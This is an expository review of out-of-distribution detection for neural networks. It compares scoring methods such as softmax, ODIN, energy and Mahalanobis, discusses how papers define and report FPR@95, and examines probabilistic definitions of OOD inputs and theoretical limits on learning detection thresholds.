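# The Unclear Boundary Between In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Inputs, and How Detection Thresholds Are Chosen

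## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that do not belong with the data used to train a machine-learning model. Inputs that do belong are called in-distribution (ID). An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something that is not on the list. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores each input. If the score is high enough, the system withholds the classifier's answer and may send the input to a person instead. This is useful in medicine and driving, where a confident wrong answer can hurt someone. Researchers disagree about where the boundary between ID and OOD inputs lies, and they choose the score at which a detector should flag an input in several different ways.

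*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses 14,427 dermatology cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from an ordinary digital camera. In data of this kind, 26 common skin conditions account for about 80% of cases. The rest are spread across many rare conditions, 199 of them in this dataset, some with a single case each. A classifier that covers only the 26 common conditions will assign one of them even to a patient who has a rare condition. Guha Roy and colleagues therefore counted the 26 as ID and the 199 as OOD, and looked for a detector that would flag the rare conditions so that a clinician could take over.

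The study treated a skin condition as in-distribution if it had at least 100 cases and out-of-distribution if it had fewer. This cutoff relates to how many examples a network needs to learn a condition, and doesn't correspond to any difference in the skin itself.

An OOD detector compares the OOD score $S(x)$ of an input $x$ with a threshold $\lambda$. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines the rule so that the detector flags $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it as ID otherwise. A higher score here always means that the input is more likely to be OOD. Many papers score in the opposite direction, so some of the formulas below have their signs flipped.

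### Three ways to compute the score

Statisticians were looking for outliers long before deep learning, but *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the task in its present form. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and with an easy way to test detectors, which is to treat one existing dataset as ID and another as OOD.

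Their score uses what the classifier already computes. A classifier network ends with one raw number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low maximum as a sign of OOD, so $1 - \max_i p_i(x)$ can serve as the OOD score. The probability itself is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The method still works because a detector only needs to compare inputs, and real digits tend to get an even higher top probability. In 90% of random pairs, the noise image had a lower top probability than a correctly classified digit.

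A year later, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that keeps this score but widens the gap between ID and OOD images. ODIN divides all the logits by a large constant (the "temperature", 1,000 in the paper's main illustration) before applying softmax. It also shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the top probability, which tends to raise the score of ID images more than OOD ones. Liang and colleagues tested it on a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from another photograph collection as the OOD images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images also accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Some of that gain may come from tuning. They chose the temperature and the size of the pixel shift using 1,000 held-out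 images from each OOD dataset, and people who deploy a detector usually have no such sample.

The energy score starts from a weakness of softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits: a network with three classes gives the same probabilities for logits of 10, 0 and 0 as for logits of 12, 2 and 2. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

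$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

With the temperature $T$ at 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −12. Training pushes the energy of ID inputs down, so an input with higher energy is more likely to be OOD. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image of a house number. The network's top probabilities for the two are almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, again with 95% of ID images accepted, the energy score missed an average of 33% of OOD images, compared with 51% for softmax. On two of the six, though, it ranked images slightly worse overall than softmax did. New detectors still build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026), for example, first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get large logits regardless of the image.

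Mahalanobis distance leaves the classifier's outputs alone and works further back, in feature space, meaning the list of numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for each image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to describe how features spread around those averages. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class:

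$$S(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $f(x)$ is now the feature vector. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks distances along directions in which ID features vary a lot anyway, and stretches them along directions in which ID features hardly vary. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the softmax baseline missed 68% of OOD images and ODIN missed 13%. The plain distance missed 45%, so by itself it lost to ODIN. It took a pixel nudge like ODIN's, plus scores from several layers at once, to bring the misses down to 4%.

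None of the three is simply the best. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found no single winner across datasets.

### Kinds of shift

An input can differ from the training data through a semantic shift, which introduces classes absent from training, or a covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. A patient with a 27th condition is an example of semantic shift. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a covariate shift in a different skin classifier, which sorts lesions into benign and malignant. They trained it on about 25,000 images free of ink, rulers and color charts, then tested detectors on images with pen marks or color charts. A malignant lesion with a pen mark beside it is still malignant, so the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability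 of each label given the image, does not.

Whether a detector should flag the pen-marked lesion depends on how OOD is defined. Anthony and colleagues counted the lesion as OOD. Zhang and colleagues would count it as ID because the classifier was trained on its label. Their example is a blurry photograph of a dog, which a good classifier should recognize as a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most of the field would also count such inputs as ID, but they allow that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, there may be good reason for a model to reject anything that deviates from its training data.

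Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. For the dermatology classifier, an unfamiliar rash is near-OOD and a photograph of a car is far-OOD. The criterion for this division can vary between datasets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted by content, with other photographs of objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that sorting by content became ambiguous, so they called a dataset near-OOD if detectors performed badly on it.

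An OOD input that resembles the ID data can also be easier to detect than one that does not. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors generally caught red ink, which is roughly the color of the lesions, more easily than black ink. For the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC (the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input) was 31.5% higher for red ink. They suggest this is because color differences lie along directions in which ID features already vary widely, and the Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to those directions. From here on, "near" and "far" refer to how closely an input resembles the ID data, not to how hard it is to detect.

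### Two errors and two overlapping curves

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. In the skin clinic, a false alarm means a clinician spends time on a case the classifier could have handled. After a miss, the classifier names a disease the patient does not have.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that the scores of ID inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If the detector flags scores above a threshold of 1.645, it raises false alarms on 5% of ID inputs, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. It misses about 36% of OOD inputs, because the threshold is 0.355 standard deviations below the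 OOD mean. If the OOD mean were 4 instead of 2, the detector would miss about 1% of OOD inputs at the same threshold.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate, OOD mean 2 | Miss rate, OOD mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.355 | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 1% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 63% | 5% |

Further down the table, false alarms decrease and misses increase. Because the curves overlap, no threshold can bring both to zero. A better score can separate the curves further, as in the last column, but the threshold only determines how the remaining error is split between the two types. The best split depends on how harmful each type of error is and on the base rate, which is the share of the detector's inputs that are OOD.

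Real scores overlap even on easy problems, though they do not follow neat bell curves. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The two datasets look very different, and the AUROC was 0.97, but the network assigned very high confidence to some of the clothes and very low confidence to some badly formed digits. A threshold strict enough to catch every garment would therefore also flag real digits.

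### The two meanings of FPR@95

Most papers report a detector's errors as "FPR@95", which is easy to misread because papers differ in which inputs they treat as positive. In statistics, a false positive is a negative case that a test wrongly marks as positive. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positives. Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that raise false alarms when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

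For the two curves above, both versions are 36% because the curves have the same width. If the OOD scores instead have a standard deviation of 2, with their mean still at 2, the miss-rate version is 43% and the false-alarm version is 90%. The same detector then looks close to useless under the false-alarm convention but only mediocre under the miss-rate convention.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers report different metrics under the same name, and that some never state which class is positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that such papers cite one another while switching between the two computations without explanation. The *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) took ID as positive, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues takes OOD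 as positive. AUROC does not have this problem because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores reversed. From here on, FPR@95 means the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is the common usage and the one in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

### Which inputs to flag, and where to put the threshold

All of these error rates can be computed only if every test input is already labeled ID or OOD. Suppose the pen-marked lesion scores 1.8 and the threshold is 1.645, so the detector flags it. The same flag is a correct detection under the labels used by Anthony and colleagues and a false alarm under those used by Zhang and colleagues.

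There are two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is which inputs a detector should flag. Anthony and colleagues decline to draw a fixed quantitative boundary in advance because doing so "would presuppose a perfect OOD detector". That reasoning seems hasty, since the 100-case rule in the dermatology study is a definite boundary that can be stated without a detector. It is much harder to say whether this boundary, or any alternative, is the right one. The second question is where to set the threshold once inputs have been labelled ID or OOD, given that some ID and OOD inputs will get the same score.

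## Definitions based on probability

A training set is a sample from some probability distribution $P$, with density $p(x)$, so one can try to define OOD through $P$. For a single continuous number, the density times the width of a small interval gives the probability of landing in that interval. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so the interval becomes a small box in 3,072 dimensions. At least five definitions start from $P$, and the same input can be OOD under one and in-distribution under another.

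### Drawn from a different distribution

Hendrycks and Gimpel described OOD detection as telling whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) still uses that definition, under which an input $x$ is OOD if it came from some distribution $Q \neq P$, where $P$ is the training distribution.

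This definition classifies an input by its source, not its appearance. If the inputs are numbers drawn from the earlier pair of bell curves, centered on 0 for ID and on 2 for OOD, the number 1 is equally likely under both. It is ID if the first source produced it and OOD if the second did, but the number alone cannot show which did. Two hospitals could likewise produce the same photograph. Someone who knew the source of every input would have no borderline cases under this definition, but a detector gets only the image. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that if $Q$ sometimes produces inputs that $P$ can also produce, every detector makes some errors, even one that knows $P$ exactly.

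"Different" is also very broad. If eczema makes up 30% of a clinic's cases one year and 31% the next, the two years have different distributions, and under a literal reading of the definition, every photograph from the second year is OOD. A single image also does not belong to one particular distribution, because any training image could have come from a distribution that produces only that image.

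Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They worry that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by the names, photographs with added blur would be transformed, photographs from a second hospital related, images of everything except the training classes complement, and computer-generated noise synthetic. A detector that catches noise may well miss photographs from the second hospital, so it matters which type a paper used, and Farquhar and Gal provide a template for reporting it. The types classify the possible $Q$s but don't specify how much blur makes a distribution different enough to count as OOD.

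The definition does at least separate OOD inputs from outliers. Li and colleagues use "outlier" for a data point that differs a lot from the others, and such a point may come from a low-density region of $P$. A very unusual case from the clinic that supplied the training data is an outlier but not OOD. An input from another source can be OOD even if it looks entirely ordinary.

Li and colleagues argue that nearly all existing detectors measure something other than the source of an input. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, which are clearly out-of-distribution under the definition because they come from a different source. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

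### Outside the support, or outside the convex hull

The support of $P$ is, roughly, the set of inputs that $P$ can produce. If OOD means "outside the support", whether an input is OOD depends on the input alone, and the boundary is sharp. However, the support of a normal distribution is the whole number line, so no value is OOD, not even one 50 standard deviations from the mean, where the density is tiny but not zero.

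Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find it reasonable to think that the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however many images were sampled, though they concede that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) are more skeptical. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, they point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a normal distribution) makes the density positive everywhere, so noise too faint to see would change every house number from OOD to ID. Such a definition is of little use unless we know exactly how the images were produced.

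A finite training set does not reveal its distribution's support anyway. Its convex hull is something one can compute: the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. An input $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points $x_i$,

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that ordinary test images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They start from a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier points unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. This threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions, and it has about 460 digits at 3,072 dimensions.

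Real images are not uniformly distributed in a ball, so "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" also reports an experiment on real images. The experiment used random subsets of the 512 features that a network pretrained on the ImageNet photographs computes for each image, and measured how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Features used | Handwritten digits | CIFAR | ImageNet |
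|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Using all 512 features could not raise the shares, because a point inside the hull stays inside with fewer coordinates. The shares fell just as steeply with raw pixels.

These test images are ID by any ordinary standard, and the networks classify them well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates the geometry in two dimensions with a distribution in which every sampled point lies outside the hull of the others, as points on a circle do. In high dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary, so nearly every sampled point lies outside the hull of the others. The hull also contains images that are OOD by the same ordinary standard, because it includes every average of training images. Examples are the pixel-by-pixel average of a dog and a truck,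 and the gray smear produced by averaging the whole training set.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to find a low-dimensional space underlying the last hidden layer of typical classifiers. Most test samples lie inside the hull in that space, so whether an image is inside or outside depends on how it is represented. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, even where most samples satisfy it. Distance from the hull may be more informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in image classification fall outside the training hull, but only to a limited extent. A rule based on that distance would need a cutoff, which the hull does not supply.

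### Low density

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a softer version of the support definition, which counts $x$ as OOD if its density $p(x)$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\lambda$. A common choice of $\lambda$ leaves 95% of the probability on the ID side. But Le Lan and Dinh note that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a standard normal distribution. One can leave out both tails, only the right tail, or a thin slice around the mean from about −0.063 to 0.063. The density rule leaves out both tails, and that choice needs some justification.

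A generative model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like its training data, contrary to the intuition that low density means unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the density of images it had not seen. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher than the typical CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained on clothing pictures likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density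 to unfamiliar images. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) argues that it is not paradoxical for OOD data to have a higher likelihood than ID data. If $P$ is the standard normal distribution and the OOD data come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the average log density under $P$ is −1.42 for ID data and −0.92 for OOD data. The OOD average is higher because the OOD data are concentrated where $P$ is densest. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that something similar happens with the house-number images, which have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance.

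Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this more generally. The average log density of data from $Q$ under a model $p$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) - H(Q)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the model, and the entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out $Q$ is. For the narrow normal distribution, the divergence lowers the average log-density by 1.81, but the lower entropy (−0.88, against 1.42 for $P$) raises it by 2.30. An OOD dataset of plain, predictable images can therefore get a high density while being far from the training data.

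Le Lan and Dinh's objection goes deeper, since it applies even to single points and perfect models. Density depends on the coordinates in which one writes the input. Let $X$ be uniform on $(0,1)$. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no point looks more unusual than another. Now record $Y = X^2$ instead. This loses no information, because $X = \sqrt{Y}$. But squaring changes the spacing between points: an interval of width $dx$ at $x$ becomes one of width $2x\,dx$, and the same probability has to cover the new width. The density of $Y$, at the point that used to be $x$, is

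$$p_Y(x^2) = \frac{p_X(x)}{2x} = \frac{1}{2x},$$

which is 50 at $x = 0.01$ and about 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. A rule that flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density now flags every $x$ above 0.95. If one had recorded $1-(1-X)^2$, the same rule would flag every $x$ below 0.05.

They prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching or squeezing a single coordinate can make the density equal to that score at every point. Requiring a standard form, such as coordinates in which the data follow a standard normal distribution, does not solve the problem. With two or more dimensions, there is always a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen points.

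Engineers chose pixel values as coordinates for images when they designed sensors and image formats, though these coordinates may seem natural. To show that pixel values can mislead, Le Lan and Dinh constructed an image in which almost all the pixels are near-black and a few are white. The near-black pixels vary over a range of shades while the white ones hardly vary, so the rare white pixels have about the same probability density as the common near-black ones. The density rule therefore misses the white pixels and flags only one particular dark gray that the eye barely notices.

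A possible reply is that a digital image is a list of whole numbers, so it has an actual probability rather than a density, and re-encoding the image does not change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but note that someone must still choose how finely to divide the inputs, and that this choice can determine whether two similar inputs count as the same or as different. In text, for example, the probabilities depend on how one splits words into units.

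Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give another defense of density. If house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, their true density is zero in every coordinate system, and a perfect model would rank them last. On this view, Glow's density estimates for them are wrong, but a small error is enough to produce the wrong ranking. Suppose $P$ spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a model shifts 1% of the total onto 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each ID image. The model looks nearly perfect by the usual measure and produces an OOD image only once in a hundred samples, yet it ranks every OOD image above every ID image.

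Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that models like Glow make this error because they learn correlations between neighboring pixels more than the content of the image. Images of house numbers are smooth, so they fit these correlations well. Researchers have also trained generative models to assign lower density to a chosen set of OOD images, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found that ID likelihoods could stay high under this training. This suggests that the models can represent a better density than the one ordinary training finds.

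So model error is a plausible explanation of the house-number result. It is a weaker defense of the low-density definition, because it works only when the supports of the two datasets do not overlap. In that case the support is enough to separate the datasets, and differences in density within it are not needed.

### Atypical inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues also noticed that samples from Glow never looked like house numbers, despite the high density Glow assigned to them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a geometric explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. An input can have a high density but almost never be sampled from $P$ if the region around it has very little volume.

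A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the distance is usually close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. About 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about $10^{667}$ times higher than at a distance of 55.4, but the shell around that distance has so much more volume that it contains nearly all the samples.

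The typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to its average value. For a single input, the condition is

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H(P) \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, the average of $-\log p(x)$. For the standard normal distribution this simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|r^2 - d| \le \epsilon$, with $r$ the distance from the origin, so the typical set is a thin shell. Inputs with unusually high density now count as OOD along with those of unusually low density. In practice Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy from the training data and set $\epsilon$ by simulation on held-out ID data. The resulting test caught several of the OOD datasets that had fooled the density rule, though how well it worked on a given pair of datasets varied drastically with the generative model.

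However, this definition depends only on distance from the origin, so it also fails badly in some cases. For example, a point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are all zero lies in the middle of the shell and therefore counts as perfectly typical, even though a standard normal coordinate will in practice never reach 55.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath question why the typical set should mark the boundary. For 100 independent coin flips with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, although that is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. If the reason for using the typical set is that it is small and contains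 nearly all the probability, the new set is a better choice, and it makes the replaced sequence OOD. The typical set is special because its members are all about equally probable, but Zhang et al. see nothing in the purpose of OOD detection that requires this.

I think this argument shows that typicality isn't the only defensible definition, but it doesn't make 100 heads look ordinary. Someone who saw 100 heads would suspect that a different coin had been used, which requires having another coin in mind. The next definition is based on this idea.

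Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the coordinates where $P$ is uniform, every point has the same density, so every point is typical. Researchers have tried to fix the blind spots by checking more than density. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) transform the input so that ID data turn into white noise, then check whether the result looks like white noise, which a lone spike of 55.4 would not. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) combine the typicality test with a classical test that uses the gradient of the likelihood.

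### More likely under a named alternative

A detective does not ask only how improbable the evidence is if the suspect is innocent. It also matters how probable it is if the suspect is guilty. The corresponding definition names an alternative distribution with density $p_{\text{out}}$ and counts $x$ as OOD if the likelihood ratio

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(x)}$$

is above a threshold. Zhang and Wischik argue that this is the principled way to detect OOD inputs, on the strength of a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma: for any given false alarm rate, no other rule has a lower miss rate against that alternative. The ratio also solves the coordinate problem. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

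The drawback is that whether an input is flagged depends on the choice of alternative distribution. Suppose $P$ is again the standard normal distribution, and an input is flagged if the ratio is above 1.

| Alternative | LR at $x=-2$ | LR at $x=0$ | LR at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.002 | 0.14 | **7.4** |
| Mean −2, standard deviation 1 | **7.4** | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | about 0 | **10** | about 0 |

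Each of the three inputs is OOD under one alternative and ID under the other two. Similarly, the photograph of a skin lesion with a pen mark beside it is OOD if the alternative is "photographs with pen marks" and probably ID if the alternative is "photographs of rare diseases".

A method with no stated alternative still has an implicit one. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, the likelihood ratio ranks inputs exactly as the low-density rule does, so using that rule amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly. A distribution that is even in $X$ is not even in $X^2$, which is why the rule's results changed with the coordinates. Zhang and Wischik show that several other methods also have alternatives built into them. One uses training images with random perturbations, another trains a second model on a large, general collection of images, and a third uses the length of the compressed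 image file, which amounts to an alternative that favors simple images. Even a score based on the classifier's uncertainty corresponds to an alternative, though nobody seems to know what inputs from it would look like.

The likelihood ratio also explains an experiment by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. They treated a Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true distribution $P$, so that they knew the true density, and then briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first. With photographs of celebrity faces as the OOD data, the true density reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model's density reached 0.98. The second model's errors happened to lower the density of faces more than that of ID images. Where the supports overlap, a more accurate $p$ can make a worse detector, because the best score is the likelihood ratio, not $p$.

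### What a single score cannot detect

If every alternative needs its own rule, it would be convenient to have one score that did reasonably well against all of them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that there is none. Their theorem has four premises:

- The detector judges one input at a time.
- It bases the decision on a single number $\phi(x)$. This can be any function of the input, and may even use the true $P$.
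- The number discards information, in that different inputs from $P$ share the same value of $\phi$.
- The OOD data may come from any distribution other than $P$.

Some $Q \neq P$ therefore produces the same distribution of scores as $P$. At every threshold, the detector flags the same share of inputs from both, so it does no better than guessing. The proof constructs $Q$ by moving probability among inputs with the same value of $\phi$, which leaves the distribution of $\phi$ unchanged.

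For a two-dimensional example, let $P$ be a standard normal distribution in the plane and let $\phi$ be the log density, which depends only on distance from the origin. Suppose every sample moves along its circle, staying at the same distance from the origin, until it reaches the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. The new distribution lies entirely on that line, but its scores are identical to the original ones. The typicality score also depends only on distance, so it fails too. Using the difference between the two coordinates as the score would catch every moved point without a false alarm, since the difference is always zero for these points and almost never zero for samples from $P$, but this score would miss some other out-of-distribution inputs.

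The theorem no longer applies if we restrict the fourth premise to specific alternatives, because the likelihood ratio is then available again. It also does not apply to a detector that sees a whole batch of inputs at once, which violates the first premise. The proof constructs the undetectable $Q$s to defeat a given score, so it does not establish whether they ever occur in practice.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the theorem by showing that two different alternatives can also share one distribution of scores, so a single score cannot distinguish them. They recommend measuring many statistics of each input, so that a detector can identify the kind of shift as well as detect it. But any fixed rule for flagging inputs, however many statistics it uses, reduces them to a 0 or 1 and so discards information. There is still some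 $Q$ whose inputs it flags exactly as often as inputs from $P$. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that most remedies for the house-number problem still rely on one or a few numbers computed from the likelihood.

### When a detector can learn the boundary

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask a broader question. Forget any particular score: can some learning method find a good boundary, given enough ID data and no OOD data? In their setup, OOD inputs are those whose labels are absent from training. A classifier $h$ assigns each input either to a training class or to one extra class, "OOD", and its risk combines its errors on the two kinds of input:

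$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on OOD errors. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given $n$ ID examples, comes within $\epsilon(n)$ of the lowest risk that any available classifier achieves. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must be the same for every $\alpha$ and every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and it must shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

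If the ID and OOD distributions can be any pair, learning is impossible for any set of classifiers that can distinguish ID from OOD inputs at all. The training data do not depend on the OOD distribution, so the algorithm cannot use them to find a boundary that works for every possible OOD distribution.

Learning is still impossible with fewer pairs of ID and OOD distributions if the distributions in at least one pair overlap, some available classifiers make no ID errors, and others make no OOD errors. For the normal distributions with means 0 and 2, calling everything ID gives zero ID risk and calling everything OOD gives zero OOD risk, but no single rule achieves both. The best cutoff is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$ but about 2.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. No amount of ID data is enough to find the best cutoff, because ID data reveal neither $\alpha$ nor the OOD mean. Fang and colleagues conjecture that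 learning may be possible despite ID-OOD overlap in some cases with several ID classes, if those classes overlap one another, because then no classifier has zero ID risk.

Even without overlap, learning is impossible when three conditions hold together: for every input, at least one available classifier would flag it as OOD; there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept as ID; and the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification.

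Learning does become possible if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, the network is large enough, and the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet the last condition, since there are $256^{3072}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. But that number has about 7,400 digits, and the result concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit. With a single ID class, a detector could satisfy the definition by memorizing the training set, accepting every image in it and flagging all others. Its false alarms would vanish only after it had memorized far more images than anyone could collect, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

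One result is closer to practice because developers work with a limited number of ID datasets. If the number of possible ID distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier is nearly the best on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

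The other result concerns far-OOD data, which Fang and colleagues define as data where every OOD input is more than some distance $\tau$ from the ID support. If the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable, a detector can succeed by flagging inputs that are far from their nearest training examples. With enough data, almost every ID input is within $\tau$ of a training example, while no OOD input is. In thousands of dimensions, this may again require an enormous number of examples, unless the ID data occupy a small part of the space.

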